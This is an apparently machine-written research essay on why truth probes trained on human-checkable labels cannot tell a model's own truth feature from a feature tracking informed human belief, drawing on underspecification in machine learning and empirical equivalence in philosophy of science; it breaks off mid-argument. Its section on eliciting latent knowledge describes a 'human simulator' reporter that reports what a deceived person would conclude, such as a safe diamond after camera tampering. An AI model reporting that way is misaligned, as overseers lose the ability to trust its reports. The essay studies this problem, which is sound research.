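# Underspecification and empirically equivalent hypotheses as precedents for the non-identifiability of truth features

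## Two features that agree on every label people can supply

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal state whether a statement is true. Researchers hope to use these probes to learn what information about the world a model encodes, even when the text it produces is wrong or misleading. Training a probe requires statements labeled true or false, and people can supply those labels only for statements they are able to check.

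This restriction matters because a model may carry two internal quantities that look alike. The truth feature, T, tracks whether a statement is true, as far as the model can tell. The informed-belief feature, B, tracks whether well-informed people would judge the statement true. Well-informed people are right about statements that people can check, so T and B agree there, and a probe that reads B fits the labels as well as one that reads T. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, which means that no amount of data of the same kind can single out one hypothesis.

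Two other fields faced a similar problem earlier. In machine learning, a training procedure is underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. In the philosophy of science, two theories are empirically equivalent when they agree on every available observation but describe different worlds. Both fields have standard responses, but how much these help with probes depends on the exact form of the problem.

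### Activations and probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer, the model computes several thousand numbers for each token, called activations, which together define a point in a space with that many dimensions. Properties the model computes often correspond to directions in this space, so that statements with a property lie further along its direction than statements without it.

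A linear probe is a way of finding such a direction. Write φ(x) for the activations that a statement x produces. The probe computes

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b),

where θ is a list of weights, b is an offset, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b until p(x) is close to 1 for the true statements in the training set and close to 0 for the false ones. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used a typical recipe. They took 800 true and 800 false statements, read the model's activations at the last token of each, and fitted a logistic regression. Neuroscience has a close counterpart, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes: researchers there apply linear classifiers to brain scans to decode what information a brain represents at a given moment. With a language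 model they have the advantage of seeing every activation exactly.

A probe that scores well shows that the activations contain something that separates the labelled statements, but the score doesn't identify what it is. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may follow a related property, such as coherence or the likelihood of a statement appearing in text. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports experiments in which probes were trained on outside collections of true and false statements, then applied to the model's answers. The probes seemed to follow the model's own judgment, which sometimes differed from the facts. The definition of T therefore includes the words "as far as the model can tell", which means that T is wrong wherever the model is wrong.

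### Why a model might carry both

A model trained to predict text may learn to represent truth because doing so can improve its predictions. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that truth is a useful feature for many tasks. For instance, a passage that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate, so a model that represents whether the opening is accurate can better predict the rest.

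The same training gives a model reason to represent human belief, since people wrote most of the text and generally wrote what they thought. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives a simple picture in which a writer forms an intention to communicate something consistent with their beliefs and desires, and the text expresses that intention. A system predicts the text better if it can estimate the beliefs behind it. If the experts of some period share a mistake, their textbook will repeat it, and a good predictor has to predict the mistake, whatever else it represents about the subject.

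Experiments suggest that language models can represent a fact separately from someone's belief about it. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct short stories in which the main character either sees a change or misses it. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. If Noor misses the swap, she believes the false statement that the pitcher contains oat milk. The researchers trained some linear probes to predict whether a statement was true in the story and others to predict whether the character believed it. Probes on many of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, accurately predicted truth. On most of these heads, probes for the character's belief did no better than chance, but on a group in the middle layers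 they exceeded 80% accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues then pushed the model's activations along the direction for "the character believes it and it is false". Its accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on questions about what a mistaken character believes, but fell from 95% to 85% on stories in which the character saw the change. The model evidently uses these directions to some extent. The review in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also reports evidence that belief representations become more reliable with larger models and with training to follow instructions.

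The Noor experiment is a small example of this problem. When Noor sees the swap, her belief matches the facts, so every statement gets the same label whether it is labeled for truth or for her belief. If the researchers had written only stories of that kind, their truth probes and belief probes would have had identical training data. They could tell the two apart because they also wrote stories in which Noor is mistaken, and because, having written the stories themselves, they knew what was in the pitcher.

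Sturgeon and colleagues tested something closer to the beliefs of a whole community. They had models play historical figures and compared false claims that the figure's era accepted (for Darwin, that a luminiferous ether transmits light) with false claims on the same topics that it rejected. With a role-play prompt, the truth probe penalized the accepted falsehoods less than the rejected ones for all 15 characters. But after the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak in character, the accepted falsehoods scored only 0.43 on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

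These experiments do not isolate B. Noor's belief follows from a few sentences in the prompt, and Darwin's matters only while the model is playing Darwin, whereas B would be a standing estimate of informed opinion on any subject. The experiments do make it plausible that a model that can track particular people's beliefs could also track informed opinion. The existence of T on difficult subjects is also an assumption. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that truth probes generalize markedly worse once a statement takes even a few more steps to evaluate. If the model has not worked out the answer to a hard question, T does not exist for that question, and there is no choice to make between T and B.

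### Burns's short list of candidates

Burns and colleagues wanted to find what a model knows without relying on human labels. For each yes-or-no question, they wrote two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no", so that exactly one was true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the activations along which the probabilities for the two statements add up to about 1 and neither is near one half.

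Across ten datasets and five models, the resulting probes averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, averaged 67.2%, and probes trained with labels averaged 83.7%. The researchers also put a run of wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt. For one model, UnifiedQA, this cut the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probes stayed above 80%. So the method recovered something related to truth that did not simply follow the model's output.

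But B would pass the same test. Well-informed people who accept a statement reject its negation, so a feature that tracks their verdicts is just as consistent as one that tracks the truth. The accuracy figures can't distinguish the two features either, because people had the answers to all the questions in the ten datasets. Burns did not claim to have distinguished them. He thought the models of the time might contain only a rough feature for what a human would call true, and that a separate feature for the model's own view might appear in later models that knew more than people do.

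Burns had a plan for that case. He expected a model to represent only a small number of "truth-like" features consistently, because it would often be useful for a model to compute whether a statement is true and whether people would think so, but hardly ever whether Bill Gates would think so. The plan was to search for a feature that is consistent under negation, then for another uncorrelated with it, and to continue until the list was complete. That would leave a few candidates to choose from. One bit of information is enough to choose between two candidates, and three bits are enough for eight. Burns usually imagined needing between one and three bits, and did not think that ten, enough for 1,024 candidates, would be much worse. For the last bit, he suggested using each candidate's confidence on questions that no human can answer.

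Later work gives some reason for caution about the first stage. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) list human beliefs among the features that may stand out more in a model than truth does. None of the range of methods they tested performed reliably on data with competing features, such as political leaning or agreement with a character in the prompt. If the search does succeed and leaves exactly T and B, the obvious way to get the one bit needed to choose between them is to bring back the human labels.

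### The direct translator and the human simulator

A year before Burns's paper, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explained why labels might not help. In its example, an AI system guards a vault with a diamond inside and a camera pointed at the diamond. A predictor takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and would tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks normal. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering. The owners want to extract this knowledge, so they attach a second component, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

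People can train the reporter only on cases they understand. In the vault example, a weak AI operates the vault during training, so any tampering is obvious and human answers are reliable. The hope is that a reporter that learns to answer honestly in easy cases will keep doing so in hard ones.

To show how this can fail, the authors model both the predictor and the human as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables, with arrows marking which depend on which, that allows one to calculate how probable some variables are given the values of others. The predictor's network might have a variable for what object occupies each position in space, and the human's a variable for whether the diamond is in the vault. Two quite different reporters fit the training data:

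- The direct translator takes what the predictor has inferred, converts it into the human's variables, and answers from those. Once the predictor has placed the diamond in a thief's bag, the answer is that the diamond has gone.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the video, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as the answer. If the video would fool a person, the answer is wrong.

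When the human labelers make no mistakes, both reporters answer every training question correctly. They therefore have the same training loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and Christiano and colleagues find no obvious reason why training should produce the direct translator.

T corresponds to the direct translator and B to the human simulator. A reporter can be a large network, and Christiano and colleagues mostly worry that it would learn to simulate human reasoning itself, although they add that the predictor must already contain a good model of human behaviour that the reporter could reuse. A linear probe, by contrast, cannot run such a simulation itself. It can read only what the activations already contain in roughly linear form, so the human simulator is a problem for probes only if the model itself represents something like B.

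### The argument in three premises

A statement is checkable if the available labelers can reliably settle whether it is true, and uncheckable otherwise. C is the set of checkable statements, and U is the set of uncheckable ones. A trusted label marks a checkable statement as true or false, and for now counts as correct. A candidate is any feature or probe that fits all the trusted labels. A separating statement is one that two candidates classify differently.

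- **P1.** T and B give the same verdict on every statement in C.
- **P2.** All the labels come from C.
- **P3.** The choice between T and B uses only the labels.

Therefore the choice cannot favour T. By P1 and P2, the labels would be the same whether the aim was to find T or B, and by P3 nothing else affects the choice. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this complete agreement of two labels on the training data "perfect aliasing" and makes the same argument about probes for deception.

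P1 is nearly true by definition where people are concerned, because a statement counts as checkable only if informed people can get it right. P1 also requires the model to encode the correct answers, and to encode that informed people know them. This is a fair idealization for a capable model and simple factual statements. P1 would fail if B tracked popular opinion instead, because the candidates would differ on common misconceptions, which people could label correctly by looking up the answers.

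P2 describes the labelers' situation. They cannot give a trusted label to a statement in U, although someone else might be able to, or they might be able to later.

No actual training run strictly satisfies P3. When two directions fit the labels equally well, the program still returns a single probe, and which one it returns depends on factors other than the labels, such as the penalty on large weights and the layout of the activations. The labels can't show whether those factors favour T.

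### Forty labels, or nine hundred

For example, a collection might contain 1,000 statements, of which people can check 900. T and B agree on all 900 and on 70 of the other 100. The remaining 30 are the separating statements, all of them in U. If T is right about these, a probe that reads B is 97% accurate over the whole collection but 70% accurate on the statements people cannot check, which are the ones they wanted a probe for.

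Now suppose that people label 40 checkable statements and that a probe fits all 40. The effect of this evidence follows from Bayes' rule in its odds form:

posterior odds of T to B = prior odds of T to B × P(labels | T) / P(labels | B).

The probability that the probe's verdicts match all 40 labels is 1 whether it reads T or B. The likelihood ratio, which is one probability divided by the other, is therefore 1, so the labels don't change the odds. Someone who began at three to one in favour of T remains at three to one. If each label has a 2% chance of departing from the feature's verdict because of noise, the probability of 40 matches falls to about 0.45 for both candidates, and the ratio is still 1.

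Labelling all 900 checkable statements also leaves the ratio at 1. In Burns's terms, choosing between T and B requires one bit of information, and these labels provide none of it. The usual check of training on 40 statements and testing on the other 860 doesn't change the ratio either, because both candidates get a perfect score on the test.

A random sample from C never contains a separating statement, whatever its size, so collecting more labels from C would not help rule out B. If people could label statements drawn at random from the full 1,000, a sample of 40 would contain 1.2 separating statements on average and would have about a 29% chance of containing none. In the noise-free case, a single correct label on a separating statement would rule out B.

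A mistaken label, however, moves the odds in the wrong direction. Suppose one of the 40 statements was not really checkable, and informed people are confident but wrong about it while the model represents the correct answer. The label then agrees with B and contradicts T. With the same 2% allowance for noise, this label multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.98/0.02, or 49. Christiano and colleagues likewise observe that any human error in their reporters' training data favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces the error.

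## Underspecification in machine learning

Correct labels from C don't change the odds between T and B, but training still returns a probe. Something similar happens in ordinary machine learning, where researchers can retrain a predictor many times and measure how much the results differ. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) did this for image recognition, medicine, genetics and language processing in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They argue that underspecification is a key reason why predictors that do well in tests perform poorly in use.

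### Many predictors with equally low risk

A training pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a predictor. It picks a predictor f from a class F of possible ones, usually by making the error on the training data as small as it can. Developers then test f on held-out data, which come from the same distribution P as the training data but played no part in training. The test estimates the predictive risk,

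R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

which is the average, over inputs X and labels Y drawn from P, of a loss ℓ that measures how far the prediction f(X) is from Y.

D'Amour and colleagues write F* for the set of predictors whose risk on P is close to the lowest achievable, and call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many of them. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. Infinitely many solutions satisfy the system, so the equations alone do not determine which one a program returns. A probe with several thousand weights trained on 1,600 labelled statements is underspecified in much the same way.

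In a large network, the choice often depends on the random seed, a number that sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. This does little harm on data from P, where every member of F* has about the same average error. Under distribution shift their errors can differ, since each may rely on different regularities in the training data and some of those regularities fail elsewhere. F* may well contain a predictor that would work in the new setting, but selecting only by risk on P gives no basis for choosing it over the others.

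### Two epidemics with the same beginning

The simplest example in the paper is an epidemic forecast. The SIR model divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered (R). It has two parameters: β, the rate at which infected people transmit the disease, and D, the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. The numbers of susceptible and infected people change as follows:

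dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only this difference. If cases grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, doubling about every three and a half days, a disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 fits, because 0.3 − 1/10 = 0.2. So does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2, because 0.7 − 1/2 = 0.2.

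The ten-day disease turns out to be far worse. Multiplying β by D gives R0, the number of people whom one infected person infects while everyone else is still susceptible. It is 3 for the ten-day disease and 1.4 for the two-day disease. Infections peak when new cases and recoveries balance, which happens when S/N has fallen to 1/R0. To find how many people are infected at that moment, divide the equation for I by the equation for S:

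dI/dS = −1 + N/(R0·S).

Integrating from a start at which nearly everyone is susceptible gives

I/N = 1 − S/N + ln(S/N)/R0,

and setting S/N to 1/R0 gives

peak infected share = 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0.

This is about 30% for the ten-day disease and 4.5% for the two-day disease, or 300,000 and 45,000 people infected at once in a city of a million.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the SIR model itself, so the model was exactly right and the only task was to recover β and D. They fitted both parameters by gradient descent, which starts from a guess and adjusts it step by step to reduce the error. Changing the starting guess for D was enough to change the forecast. Two parameter pairs with identical fits to the early data predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

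Waiting for more cases helps only slowly. Once 1% of the population has caught the disease, the growth rates in the worked example are 0.197 and 0.193 a day, which would be very hard to tell apart in real case counts. When 10% have caught it, the rates are 0.17 and 0.13, but by then the forecast is less useful. Epidemiologists can estimate D earlier from studies of how long patients carry the virus, and once they know D, they can calculate β from the growth rate.

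### Failures that come from the training data

In the epidemic example, the right parameters fit the early data as well as any others. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with structural failure, in which the best predictor on the training distribution is the wrong one. They cite a classifier for skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, and they could base that judgment on information that was not in the photograph. A predictor that ignored the ink would therefore score worse on the training distribution than one that used it. But a classifier meant to help with diagnosis has to work before a doctor has marked the lesion.

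As a remedy, removing the ink from the photographs would reduce accuracy on the training distribution, whereas adding a requirement that rules out the bad members of F* need not. Repeating the training should also help distinguish the two problems. If the training data favour the wrong predictor, every run should go wrong in the same way, but an underspecified pipeline can return a good predictor in one run and a bad one in the next.

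Choosing between T and B is a case of underspecification as long as the labels are correct. If a label repeats a mistake that informed people make, the failure becomes structural, because B fits that label better than T does.

### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians call sets like F* Rashomon sets, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) gives a standard definition, in which a Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose error on a test dataset is within a chosen tolerance ε of the error of a reference model that performs well enough.

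Members of a Rashomon set can give different predictions for the same individual, which is called predictive multiplicity. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates how large the effect could be with a language model fine-tuned under two seeds. Both versions are 60% accurate, but their predictions agree on only 20% of inputs, the minimum possible because two versions that are each right on 60% of inputs must both be right on at least 20%. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) propose ways to reduce such conflicts, which they say undermine trust in high-stakes applications.

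Predictive multiplicity concerns disagreement on ordinary data, but T and B agree on every statement in C. Their case is closer to what *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls decision-basis multiplicity, where two models make the same decision about the same input using different features. The study looks for this with feature attributions, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a decision, but warns that differing attributions do not prove that the models work differently inside. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of the field, argues for counting any consequential difference in behaviour across the Rashomon set as multiplicity.

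Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, write distribution shift into the definition. They start with a class H of models and look for the largest subset H′ whose members satisfy these conditions:

- Each has a low risk on the training data.
- Each has a low risk on the validation data, which come from the same distribution.
- Any two give different predictions on almost every input from a shifted distribution.

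The degree of underspecification is vol(H′)/vol(H), the fraction of the class that H′ takes up. Taken literally, the condition on shifted inputs is too strict for yes-or-no tasks, because three classifiers cannot all give different outputs for the same input. It would also exclude T and B, which differ on only some of the statements in U. A weaker condition, that the models differ on a substantial share of shifted inputs, preserves the idea.

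Teney and colleagues conclude that one can't use accuracy in the training domain to select for accuracy under shift without further assumptions. All the members of H′ already do well in the training domain, so their scores there don't show which will do well on the shifted inputs where they differ. Teney and colleagues accept that choosing the most accurate model may still be a useful rule of thumb, because real data have some structure that carries over from one setting to another, but they add that nobody yet understands when the rule holds.

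### What retraining revealed

D'Amour and colleagues tested whether underspecification matters in practice by retraining models after changing a detail that should have made no difference, usually the random seed. They checked that the resulting predictors did about equally well on held-out data, then applied stress tests, which could compare performance across subgroups, shift the whole dataset or alter individual inputs. They treated variation in the stress-test results as a sign of underspecification if it was large, hard to predict from held-out performance, and systematic rather than due to chance errors.

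In an image-recognition experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, were trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Their accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 0.759, with a standard deviation of only 0.001. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, the average fell to 0.197 and the standard deviation rose to 0.024. The effect depended on the type of corruption, and changes in brightness gave a standard deviation of just 0.003. The ordinary test scores did not help identify which copy handled pixelation best, and the small differences between them were about what chance errors would produce.

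The language experiment used the 340-million-parameter version of BERT, an early language model. The researchers pretrained it five times from different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, which gave 100 predictors. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, and every predictor's ratings had a correlation with human ratings between 0.87 and 0.90. For many professions, the stress test measured whether a predictor rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The researchers then correlated the results with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across predictors, so some relied on gender much more than others.

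Good performance on the task did not require relying on gender. Across the 100 predictors, the rank correlation between task performance and reliance on gender was only 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval reaching down to about zero. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy stayed between 0.960 and 0.965 while the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Predictors that shared a pretraining seed tended to resemble each other, particularly on the pronoun task, so the differences arose partly in pretraining, before the model had seen any labelled examples of either task.

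Underspecification can occur without a large network, as it does in polygenic risk scores, which are linear models that predict a trait from many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants often occur together so regularly that a score can use any one of them to represent the whole cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of variants from the clusters. All performed similarly on people from the British population that supplied the training data, but their performance varied far more on a "non-British" group. Performance on the two groups was only weakly correlated (rank correlation 0.135). The score using variants selected by a widely used genetics program performed slightly better than the others on the British data but no better on the other group.

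The medical results are less uniform. Ten models for diagnosing eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Ten models for skin conditions varied within some skin types, but for most types chance could account for the variation. The clearest clinical case was a model that predicted acute kidney injury. Hospitals usually take routine blood samples in the morning and extra ones when a patient needs closer watching, so the timing of a test carries information about risk. When the researchers shifted the times in the records, two models that differed only in their random seed each changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients or at different times. A version trained without the timestamps did just as well on ordinary data, so the models did not need them for the task.

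### Stable results can still be arbitrary

Retraining with new seeds explores only part of F*, and D'Amour and colleagues say that their method underestimates the problem. An experiment by Teney and colleagues, which closely resembles probing, shows how much retraining can miss. The task was to learn to recognize tumours in microscope images from several hospitals, then recognize them in images from other hospitals. The researchers froze a trained image network and trained only a linear classifier on its final activations. With ordinary training, the classifier was 68.4% accurate on images from the new hospitals and varied by only about 0.1 points between seeds. Someone who looked only at repeated runs would have thought that the data determined the answer.

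They then trained 12 linear classifiers together on the same activations. A penalty pushed the classifiers to rely on different directions, and a constraint kept them to directions along which the data varied. The best of the 12 reached 81.6% accuracy on the new hospitals. The researchers identified it using labels from those hospitals, because accuracy on familiar hospitals did not correlate with accuracy on new ones. They found that labels for 1% of the images from the new hospitals, fewer than a thousand, would have ranked the classifiers almost as well as the full set.

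Getting the same direction every time a truth probe is trained is therefore weak evidence that the labels determined that direction. Logistic regression with a penalty on the squared size of the weights has exactly one best solution for a given dataset, so retraining returns that solution whether the labels or the penalty determined it.

Consistent failure is just as ambiguous, because underspecification can look like a structural failure. Teney and colleagues made images out of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, each tile on its own predicted the label perfectly. Ordinary training produced a classifier that used only the handwritten digit, the easiest tile to recognize. It was 99.8% accurate when the digit still matched the label and close to 50%, the level of guessing, when only one of the other tiles did. Since all four tiles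 predicted the label equally well in training, the preference for the digit came from the learning method. When the researchers trained several models to differ from one another, the models used the other tiles as well. *Diversify and Disambiguate*, a method from the same year, similarly trains models to disagree on shifted inputs.

Code generation offers a parallel, although researchers there use "underspecification" for a prompt that leaves out part of what the user wants. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) had language models write ten programs for each incomplete task in a set of short Python problems. In 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the setting, all ten programs behaved identically, so comparing them would not have shown that the prompt was incomplete.

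### Language models and reward models since then

The 2020 experiments used models that are small by present standards, and larger models might reach more similar solutions across training runs. D'Amour and colleagues had some evidence on this from a larger image classifier pretrained on 300 million images. On pixelated photographs, its accuracy was 0.555, compared with 0.197 for the smaller classifier, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.008 instead of 0.024. It was also much more accurate on photographs with altered contrast, but the standard deviation was higher, at 0.019 instead of 0.008.

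Reward models, which are language models fine-tuned to score responses by how much people would like them, provide a closer test. Developers use these scores to train other models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy five times for each task. This gave 25 reward models for each size and task. Within each set, accuracy on held-out data was nearly the same, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points.

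The researchers then had a language model write several responses to a prompt and scored them with each reward model. With 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue and at every model size. Some of these disagreements may have been near-ties. But reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the top response well below the score it got from the model that ranked it first, and this gap did not disappear at 3 billion parameters. Disagreement grew further when the researchers trained a language model to maximize one reward model's score, because the training made its responses less like the ones for which people had given preferences.

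Some underspecification in reward models is harmless. In the usual method, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and training depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)).

Adding any constant C(x) to every score for a prompt x leaves this probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine the constant. The constant also does not affect which response to the prompt scores highest. It matters only when comparing scores across prompts or combining several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues remove the ambiguity by adding a small term to the training objective. The disagreements in their experiment are more serious because they change the choice of response.

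Later studies of reward models give mixed evidence. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preferences, starting from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The variance of the ten scores for a response averaged above 4 on each of four test sets, and constant offsets did not explain it. But reward scores have no fixed unit, so the variance does not show how often the ten models would prefer different responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that accuracy on its new, harder test correlates highly with a reward model's usefulness in practice. This supports the rule of thumb that Teney and colleagues allowed. However, the test compares existing reward models of varying quality, which is easier than comparing models with nearly the same accuracy.

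Results from repeatedly pretraining language models are partly reassuring. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new models with between 14 million and 410 million parameters, using nine seeds at each of five sizes. Training was very consistent across seeds, apart from a few outlying runs. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The larger models diverged and then became more alike again late in training, while the smaller ones never reconverged. Models agreed more on common and grammatical words than on rare words and content words. Both findings suggest that scale helps, but they concern how models develop and predict text in general, and models that are similar in those respects can still behave differently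 on a new task.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found underspecification in a small artificial world. They pretrained 278 six-layer models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and varied only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The stress test used examples that mixed cities from the two regions. The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

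Ordinary measures were of limited use in predicting which models would generalize well. Of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, only two were among the 15 that generalized best. Median accuracy on new examples of the familiar kind was 0.89, and many models that scored high on these failed on mixed examples, although the two accuracies correlated at 0.51. The models' activations were more informative, since the top tenth of models as ranked by a linear probe included seven of the best 15.

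Yang and Park then showed that the difference in accuracy came from the activations. They trained two poor models to reproduce a good model's activations, and accuracy on mixed examples rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training the same two models to reproduce the good model's outputs left accuracy at about 0.07, even though their outputs became more similar. Copying activations also improved generalization on a different task in two real language models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters. They found the sevenfold spread only in the artificial world.

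Repeated runs do not always differ so much. *Sherpa* (2026), which trains language models to teach other models, reports three runs with different seeds. The standard deviation of the students' accuracy was 1.6 points on familiar kinds of task and 2.6 on unfamiliar ones, but three runs are too few to establish this small gap firmly. In *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (2026), by contrast, two fine-tuning runs of a 0.9-billion-parameter model under the same settings differed by up to 10.8 points on a later test, even though validation loss was stable to about 0.00005.

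Scale has improved accuracy and probably made some behaviour more consistent, but reward models with 3 billion parameters still disagreed under distribution shift. The leading language models are far larger, and these experiments do not show how much their behaviour would change if developers pretrained them again with a different random seed.

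## Empirically equivalent theories in the philosophy of science

D'Amour and colleagues had stress tests that revealed differences between their predictors. Philosophers of science ask what to believe when no such test is available, either because nobody has found one or because none is possible. They call a theory underdetermined when the evidence does not settle whether to believe it or a rival. Philosophers disagree about how often science faces questions that no evidence could settle, and about what to believe when it does.

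### Which belief to give up

Scientists rarely derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone. A classic argument for a round Earth is that someone on the shore can still see the mast of a departing ship after the hull has disappeared. Magnus (2005), in *Background Theories and Total Science*, points out that the argument depends on light travelling in straight lines. If the Earth were flat and light curved slightly towards the ground, the observer would see the same thing, because light from the hull would hit the water while light from the mast still reached the shore.

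Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, concluded in the early twentieth century that experiments test hypotheses only in groups. A failed prediction shows that at least one hypothesis in the group is false, but not which one. He discussed Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Physicists took the result to show that light is faster in air. Duhem replied that the experiment counted against the whole set of assumptions behind the particle theory's prediction, so a physicist could have kept the hypothesis that light consists of particles and changed another assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Foucault saw a greenish spot of light to the right of a whitish one,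 so even the claim about speed depended on further assumptions.

Philosophers call this problem holist underdetermination, and it arises in ordinary research. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, the astronomers Adams and Leverrier kept the theory and assumed there was an unknown planet. Their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also did not fit the theory, astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun. Vulcan does not exist, and physicists could not explain the orbit satisfactorily until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

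The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all knowledge. He described a person's beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges. Someone who expects brick houses on Elm Street and sees none can give up that belief, conclude that this is a different street, or even decide that they are hallucinating. Quine held that a person can keep any belief "come what may" by making large enough changes elsewhere in the web.

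Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, objects that a revision can be logically possible without being reasonable. To show that the choice of revision is arbitrary, Quine would have to show that the rules of good reasoning never favour one revision over another. Laudan finds that Quine examined only one such rule, that of rejecting theories that make false predictions. Laudan also distinguishes the claim that every theory has at least one equally well-supported rival from the much stronger claim that the evidence supports all rivals equally, which, unlike the first, implies that the evidence supports a flat Earth as well as it supports a round one.

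The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* answers on Quine's behalf that the rules of reasoning are also part of the web of belief, and so are open to revision. This makes it hard to find a neutral standard for calling a revision unreasonable. But it does not supply the argument that Laudan found missing, because being able to revise a rule does not give people a reason to revise it.

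### Which of several theories to believe

Contrastive underdetermination arises when the same body of evidence supports more than one theory. Duhem noticed that even if Foucault's experiment had refuted the particle theory of light beyond doubt, it would not have proved the wave theory, because light might be something neither side had imagined.

Fitting a curve to data shows how many alternatives there can be. Suppose that three measurements give the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The line y = x passes through all of them, but so does

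y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

for any number c, because the added term is zero at each measured point. At x = 4 these curves have the value 4 + 6c, so a fourth measurement there would rule out all of them but one. If the measurement is 4, then c must be zero. But multiplying the added term by (x − 4) produces another infinite family of curves, and all of these fit the four points. Each measurement eliminates infinitely many curves and leaves infinitely many.

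Any two of these curves differ somewhere, so a further measurement could distinguish them. This kind of underdetermination is transient, meaning it depends on the evidence people have so far. It is permanent if no possible evidence could settle the choice. In many famous disputes, the underdetermination was transient, and later evidence led scientists to choose. Alai (2019), in *The Underdetermination of Theories and Scientific Realism*, lists the rivalries between the wave and particle theories of light and among the systems of Ptolemy, Copernicus and Tycho Brahe, which placed the Earth and Sun differently.

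Some alternatives to standard quantum mechanics use different equations, including theories in which quantum states collapse without a measurement. Alai reports that physicists have attempted a few experiments to distinguish some of these from the standard theory and are looking for more. By contrast, interpretations of the standard equations, such as the Copenhagen interpretation, agree on every prediction in principle.

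Permanent underdetermination is the basis of a general argument against believing scientific theories:

- Every theory has rivals that are empirically equivalent to it, meaning that they have the same observable consequences.
- Evidence supports empirically equivalent theories equally.
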